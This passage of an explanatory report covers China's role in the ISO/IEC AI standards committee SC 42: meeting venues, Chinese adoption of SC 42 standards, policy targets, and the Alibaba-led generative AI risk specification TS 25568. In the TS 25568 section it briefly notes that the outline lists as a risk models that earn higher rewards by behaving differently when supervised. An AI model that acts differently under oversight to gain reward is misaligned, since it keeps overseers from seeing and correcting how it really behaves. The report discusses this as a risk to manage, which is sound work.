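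In Resolution 1, adopted in Beijing, SC 42 endorsed JTC 1's decision to move the projects of its big data working group, WG 9, to the new AI committee. The JTC 1 secretary transferred the projects on 7 May, and JTC 1 disbanded WG 9. That October, SC 42 created its own Working Group 2 for the projects.

Resolution 2 had a larger effect on what SC 42 could do. In it, the delegates asked ISO's Technical Management Board, which oversees the technical committees, to lift its exclusion of "societal concerns" from SC 42's programme. They pointed out that JTC 1 already worked on privacy, accessibility and the sustainability of data centres, and suggested topics such as algorithmic bias, human safety and eavesdropping by AI systems. The board agreed later that year. In April 2019 SC 42 started a report on ethical and societal concerns with a Swedish editor, and it has since published a standard on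 assessing the impact of AI systems on people and society.

Neither resolution can be credited to China just because the meeting was in Beijing. The move of the big data projects carried out a decision that JTC 1 had made in Vladivostok. Chinese delegates may have helped to draft the request on societal concerns, but ILNAS does not credit it to any country in its account.

Hosting brings visibility and some practical advantages. The host provides the venue and staff, its officials can address the delegates, and more of its experts can attend without travelling far. In Seoul in 2024, for example, South Korea's trade minister gave a keynote speech. But a host gets no extra vote, and the committee's chair and manager still run the meeting. The drafting committee in Seoul, which helps word the resolutions, had no Korean member. Hosting the Versailles plenary also did not help France block the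 report on data profiles.

### Where SC 42 has met since

SC 42 usually meets twice a year. It had not returned to China by October 2026.

| Plenary | Date | Place |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2018 | Beijing |
| 2 | October 2018 | Sunnyvale, California |
| 3 | April 2019 | Dublin |
| 4 | October 2019 | Tokyo |
| 5 to 10 | April 2020 to November 2022 | Online |
| 11 | April 2023 | Berlin |
| 12 | October 2023 | Vienna |
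| 13 | April 2024 | Seoul |
| 14 | October 2024 | Versailles |
| 15 | April 2025 | Delhi |
| 16 | October 2025 | Sydney |
| 17 | April 2026 | Singapore |
| 18 | October 2026 (as scheduled) | Montréal |

The Montréal entry comes from ISO's meeting calendar as of June 2026, which also provisionally lists Brazil for April 2027 and Portugal for October 2027. Planned venues do change. In November 2024, SC 42's web page still listed Italy as the venue for April 2026. ISO's calendar also shows China hosting other JTC 1 subcommittees, with SC 35 meeting in Shenzhen in July 2026 and SC 17 in Chengdu that September.

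### The Chengdu meeting in 2025

JTC 1, the parent committee of SC 42, held a plenary in Chengdu from 10 to 14 November 2025. This was not a second SC 42 plenary in China. JTC 1 lists 27 P-members as present, along with representatives of its subcommittees, including SC 42. SC 42's 2025 business plan was among the documents for the meeting.

Fan Kefeng of CESI led the 29-member Chinese delegation, according to SESEC's *China Hosted Second Plenary Meeting of ISO/IEC JTC1 in 2025*. SESEC lists several successes for the delegation. JTC 1 set up a group on neuromorphic computing, which models hardware on the brain, with Pan Gang of China as convenor. It approved the revision of a Chinese-led smart city standard and decided to publish two technology reports led by Chinese experts, on neuromorphic computing and uncrewed systems. Chinese experts also kept their posts as convenors of the groups on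 smart cities and drones.

These are gains for China in JTC 1, but none is an SC 42 office or project. China's Yu Yuntao also chairs SC 43, the JTC 1 subcommittee for brain-computer interfaces, which is a more senior post than any China has had in SC 42. In Chengdu, Yu had to answer questions from Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States about how broad SC 43's scope should be.

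## How standards move between China and SC 42

Chinese officials want to adopt suitable SC 42 standards at home and to turn Chinese standards into international ones. There is good evidence of adoption at home. China has its own versions of SC 42's standards on AI terminology and AI management systems, and other Chinese standards borrow from SC 42 more loosely. The evidence that Chinese standards become international ones is weaker. Chinese experts lead SC 42 projects, but in its 2025 reports on the Chinese AI subcommittee, SESEC does not identify any Chinese standard that became an SC 42 document. In the best-documented case, the text moved in the opposite direction, from an SC 42 draft led by an Alibaba employee into a proposed Chinese standard.

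### Policy and targets

CESI published a white paper on AI standards in January 2018, three months before SC 42 first met. The white paper's contributors saw standards as crucial to "seizing a new round of technology dominance" and to making Chinese AI products competitive abroad, according to *Chinese Interests Take a Big Seat at the AI Governance Table* (2018), a DigiChina analysis by Jeffrey Ding, Paul Triolo and Samm Sacks.

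The 2021 edition gave more practical advice. CESI recommended that the General Group and the Chinese AI subcommittee organise Chinese companies to work on international standards and contribute "Chinese wisdom" to proposals. It also wanted Chinese experts to become secretaries and convenors to strengthen China's "right to speak", a common Chinese term for influence over what international bodies discuss and decide.

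In June 2024 MIIT, SAC, the cyberspace regulator and the National Development and Reform Commission set numerical targets for 2026. China was to write more than 50 new national and sector standards, take part in at least 20 international ones, and have more than 1,000 companies applying and promoting standards. The targets appear in *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System*, which CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, published in translation in 2025.

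China has probably met the domestic target. In July 2025 SESEC counted 83 national and 53 sector AI standards as published. In August 2026 an MIIT official put the number of "key" AI standards at nearly 200, according to China Daily's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026). If both counts cover the same kinds of document, China added about 60 in a little over a year. But they may not, because SESEC's December 2025 report describes the same 83 national standards only as "identified" for the national framework, and some may still have been in development.

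The international target is easier to meet and harder to check, because the guidelines don't define what counts as taking part. Sending an expert or a set of comments might be enough, in which case China has almost certainly reached 20. SC 42 alone had far more than 20 active projects, and SAC's parent, SAMR, said in November 2026 that China had 155 expert registrations in the committee, covering all its working groups. If taking part meant leading, the 11 documents on SESEC's list would fall short, although the target also covers other committees. There appears to be no official tally for either target.

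SESEC's *Report on the SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting 2025* (2025) describes the yearly plan of the international working group in China's AI subcommittee. The group wanted to convert Chinese standards into international ones, submit more proposals to SC 42, and take leading roles in AI governance, trustworthiness and data. It also gave priority to adopting international standards that suit China. The subcommittee hoped to get its AI benchmarks accepted abroad, including ways of evaluating artificial general intelligence.

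SESEC's summary of the 2026 plan does not mention conversion. It lists generative AI risks, machine learning and knowledge enhancement as subjects in which the subcommittee wants to lead. China already had an SC 42 project in each. SESEC may have left the conversion goal out, but the list looks more like a plan to finish existing work than a plan to submit a batch of Chinese standards.

### What China takes from SC 42

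The clearest example of adoption is ISO/IEC 42001, the management system standard, which China adopted as the identical GB/T 45081-2024. A company whose management system follows the international standard should need little extra work to meet the Chinese one.

SESEC counts a terminology standard as the second that China has adopted from SC 42, but gives neither its number nor the degree of adoption. China published a terminology standard, GB/T 41867, in 2022. It appears to come from a project that CESI's 2021 white paper lists with a 2019 plan number, and SC 42 was still drafting its own terminology standard, ISO/IEC 22989, in 2021. If SESEC means GB/T 41867, the two texts may have developed side by side. Readers who need exact equivalence can check the adoption status in SAC's online catalogue.

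GB/T 46347-2025, on assessing how well organisations manage AI risks, is partly based on ISO/IEC 23894, SC 42's guidance on risk management. It follows that guidance in describing the risk management process, but adds its own model, with graded levels, a list of risk elements, capability requirements and a numerical method for rating a product. SESEC states that the standard is neither an identical nor a modified adoption.

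The Chinese part of GB/T 46347 may be older than the borrowed part. In 2021 CESI described a planned risk assessment standard that had almost the same components and sorted AI risks into technology, management and application risks. SC 42 published ISO/IEC 23894 in 2023. If the 2021 plan led to GB/T 46347, which seems likely, the drafters fitted an international process around a model they already had.

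Some borrowing from SC 42 is indirect and will not show in a Chinese standard's adoption status. In October 2025 China began work on a national standard for rating how advanced companies are in their use of AI, with Huawei and Alibaba Cloud among those leading it. The new standard builds on an earlier association standard (a type that industry groups can issue) that referred to ISO/IEC 42001.

Many other Chinese AI standards are separate domestic projects. The first three parts of GB/T 45288, on large AI models, cover general requirements, testing, and the maturity of a provider's services. They support China's regulations on synthetic content and generative AI services, so they had to fit Chinese law. The subcommittee is also preparing nine guidance documents on AI agents and another nine on grading the intelligence of devices such as phones, televisions and glasses. According to SESEC,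 some of these may later become mandatory standards.

Industrial policy also favours separate standards. Yang Lei of CESI told the subcommittee in December 2025 that China was moving towards a "closed-loop AI ecosystem", in which it would develop and supply its own chips, models and test methods. Most of the resulting standards are voluntary, but foreign companies can't safely ignore them. DigiChina compares such standards to regulation because auditors can check companies' compliance even when it isn't formally required.

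### Looking for Chinese text in SC 42

The editor of a Chinese-led project may have written the draft from scratch rather than converted a Chinese standard. Showing that a standard was converted would require comparing its text with the Chinese one, including definitions and structure, and establishing that the Chinese text came first.

CESI's 2021 lists suggest two places to start looking for text that moved between Chinese and SC 42 standards. One is a 2018 association standard on evaluating deep learning algorithms, which is older than ISO/IEC TS 4213, the Chinese-led specification on classification performance. The other is China's technical framework for knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between people, places and things. China published the framework as GB/T 42131 in 2022, two years before SC 42 published ISO/IEC 5392 on the related subject of knowledge engineering. But both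 documents were already in development in 2021, so text could have passed in either direction or not at all.

Chinese standards work also goes to bodies other than SC 42. The subcommittee's knowledge graph group reports a series of standards at the IEEE, an engineering association that publishes its own standards, and plans to turn more Chinese work into IEEE, ISO and IEC standards. A Chinese standard that has "gone international" may therefore not have gone through SC 42.

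### ISO/IEC TS 25568 on generative AI risks

The most important Chinese-led project for AI safety is probably ISO/IEC TS 25568. It began with an SAC form dated 8 April 2024, *Information technology — Artificial Intelligence — Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems*, which nominated Qing An of Alibaba to lead the project. SAC argued that ISO/IEC 23894 lacked objectives and risk sources specific to generative AI, that ISO/IEC 42001 lacked controls for it, and that no ISO standard identified who was responsible for addressing its risks.

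The idea then went through Working Group 3, which deals with trustworthiness and has an Irish convenor. The named proposer had changed by the time the NP ballot opened on 29 October 2024. ISO/IEC's ballot form of the same title (2024) lists SC 42 itself as the proposer and Heather Benko of ANSI, the committee's secretariat, as the contact. The project leader, the scope and almost all of the justification stayed the same. A search of ballot forms for SAC's name would therefore miss this project.

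ISO's outline of the specification, which accompanied the proposal, has eight objectives:

- human autonomy
- no catastrophic threat from generated knowledge
- no incitement, deception or instigation on a large scale
- accuracy
- privacy and copyright
- transparency, explainability and accountability
- fairness
- security and resilience

The outline compares each objective with its equivalent for older kinds of AI. It treats accuracy and catastrophic threats, such as easier access to knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as new objectives. Under human autonomy, it includes models that earn higher rewards by behaving differently when people are supervising them. These risks are much closer to the concerns of AI safety researchers than the mostly technical failures in TS 8200 are.

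The drafters also match risk sources to stages of a system's life and to the people who should deal with them. For example, they argue that a model's developer has difficulty managing malicious users, so companies that provide a platform or service must do some of the work. Their table assigns responsibility for malicious use to the AI provider and regulators. This division of labour is reasonable, but it also affects which company has to pay for safeguards. Alibaba both develops models and sells access to them, so it could gain or lose whether developers or providers are made responsible.

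The outline requires generated content to "align with mainstream social values and objective laws". This resembles China's rules for generative AI services, which require providers to uphold "core socialist values". Under fairness, the outline also calls for content that reflects the various preferences in society. If the final text omits the phrase about mainstream social values, that would suggest that experts from other countries had changed a distinctively Chinese element.

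The outline's sections on risk analysis, risk treatment and controls had headings but no text. Working Group 3 still had to write much of the practical guidance for organisations, and later drafts could be very different.

SAC had planned to have a committee draft by 20 August 2025 and to publish in January 2027. According to ISO/IEC's catalogue entry (2026), the committee draft stage opened on 8 May 2026, almost nine months late. ISO still listed the document at that stage in June. SAMR was still calling it a proposal in November, so SC 42 had presumably not published it.

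### The Chinese version

In December 2025 the Chinese AI subcommittee's Trustworthy AI Working Group discussed a proposal for a national standard on the same subject. According to SESEC, its main drafters came from Alibaba Cloud and had also contributed to TS 25568. They based the Chinese draft on the framework of the SC 42 draft.

An Alibaba Cloud expert told the meeting that the detailed specifications in the SC 42 text were unlikely to work in China without changes. The drafters expected to change the text so much that the Chinese standard would not count even as a modified adoption. Most of the Chinese experts supported the proposal anyway, and many wanted to publish the standard urgently, before the SC 42 specification if necessary. They hoped to set rules early and give China a first-mover advantage in shaping its own generative AI industry.

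China may therefore lead work on an international specification and use a different standard at home. The drafters of TS 25568 considered it a poor fit for China, which weakens any claim that it simply exports Chinese rules. Foreign companies could follow the international guidance and still have to do separate work for the Chinese market.

China is free to do this. Under the World Trade Organization's code for standards bodies, national standards should be based on international ones that exist or are nearly finished, except where those would be ineffective or inappropriate. Keeping the framework and changing the details may well comply with the code. Publishing first is harder to justify, because the SC 42 text had not yet reached the committee draft stage and other countries could still change the framework that the Chinese drafters had borrowed.

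### Was it the first proposal on generative AI governance?

Xinhua reported that the regulator, SAMR, called TS 25568 the world's first international standards proposal on generative AI governance and said it responded to shared risks such as deepfakes and the "poisoning" of models with bad data.

SC 42 was working on generative AI before TS 25568. SAC's own form cites an amendment to ISO/IEC 22989 that was already under way. The amendment, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2025), adds definitions for generative AI, so SAMR can fairly say it concerns terminology, not governance. The Indian-edited proposal on the quality of generative AI output reached the Versailles plenary six months after SAC's form.

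Outside ISO and IEC the claim is harder to defend. The World Digital Technology Academy, an international non-governmental organisation, released a standard for testing the security of generative AI applications in April 2024, the same month as SAC's form, so work on it must have started earlier. Whether it counts against the claim depends on whether security testing is governance and whether such an organisation's standards are "international". SAC answered "no" to the form's question about similar proposals elsewhere, but did not tick the box for having checked for overlap with other ISO projects.

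SAMR's claim is plausible if it refers to the first proposal within ISO and IEC for guidance on managing generative AI risks. It does not mean China has produced the first international standard on the subject.

### Public goods, early rules or company interests

SAMR says more broadly that China is turning its industrial experience and innovations into "global public goods". TS 25568 fits this description quite well, because deepfakes and dangerous knowledge cross borders, experts from other member countries can change the draft, and any organisation will be able to use the finished specification. Canada has already adopted TS 8200.

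The Chinese bodies involved also have commercial aims. The subcommittee's 2026 plan links closer ties with foreign standards bodies to "more global exposure and opportunities for Chinese products". In 2021 CESI called de facto standards, which become established through market use, the "assassin's mace" (decisive weapon) of industry competition. These aims don't make the standards less useful to others, and companies elsewhere also send experts to SC 42 because they expect to benefit.

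Ding, Triolo and Sacks argued in DigiChina that Chinese officials wanted to help shape the rules for AI early because they felt they had missed that chance with the global internet. Chinese companies could also earn royalties if standards required their patents. Ding, Triolo and Sacks worried that government-driven technical organisations would gain influence over AI ethics at the expense of independent civil society groups.

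The policy documents support much of this, especially the emphasis on convenor posts and the "right to speak". The argument about royalties fits SC 42 less well. SAC declared no known patents for TS 25568, and manufacturers don't need to license technology to follow guidance on managing risks, as they do to use a mobile phone standard. The concern about civil society is more persuasive because an employee of a company that sells generative AI led the drafting, although the same concern would apply equally to an American company.

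Chinese and Western standards bodies also cooperate routinely. ANSI and CESI held an exchange in 2024, and the Chinese subcommittee wants closer ties with ANSI and the European standards bodies. These contacts don't rule out competition, but they suggest that neither side regards the other's work in SC 42 as illegitimate.

Junhua Zhu describes China's approach as "state-guided but enterprise-led", which fits TS 25568 best. The 2024 guidelines set national targets but also make companies the "mainstay" of the work. SAC submitted the TS 25568 proposal, an Alibaba employee led the project, and Alibaba Cloud experts decided how much of it to reuse in China. But "enterprise-led" can give companies too much credit. It describes who writes the text better than who decides what China will support, because SAC, not Alibaba, holds China's vote.
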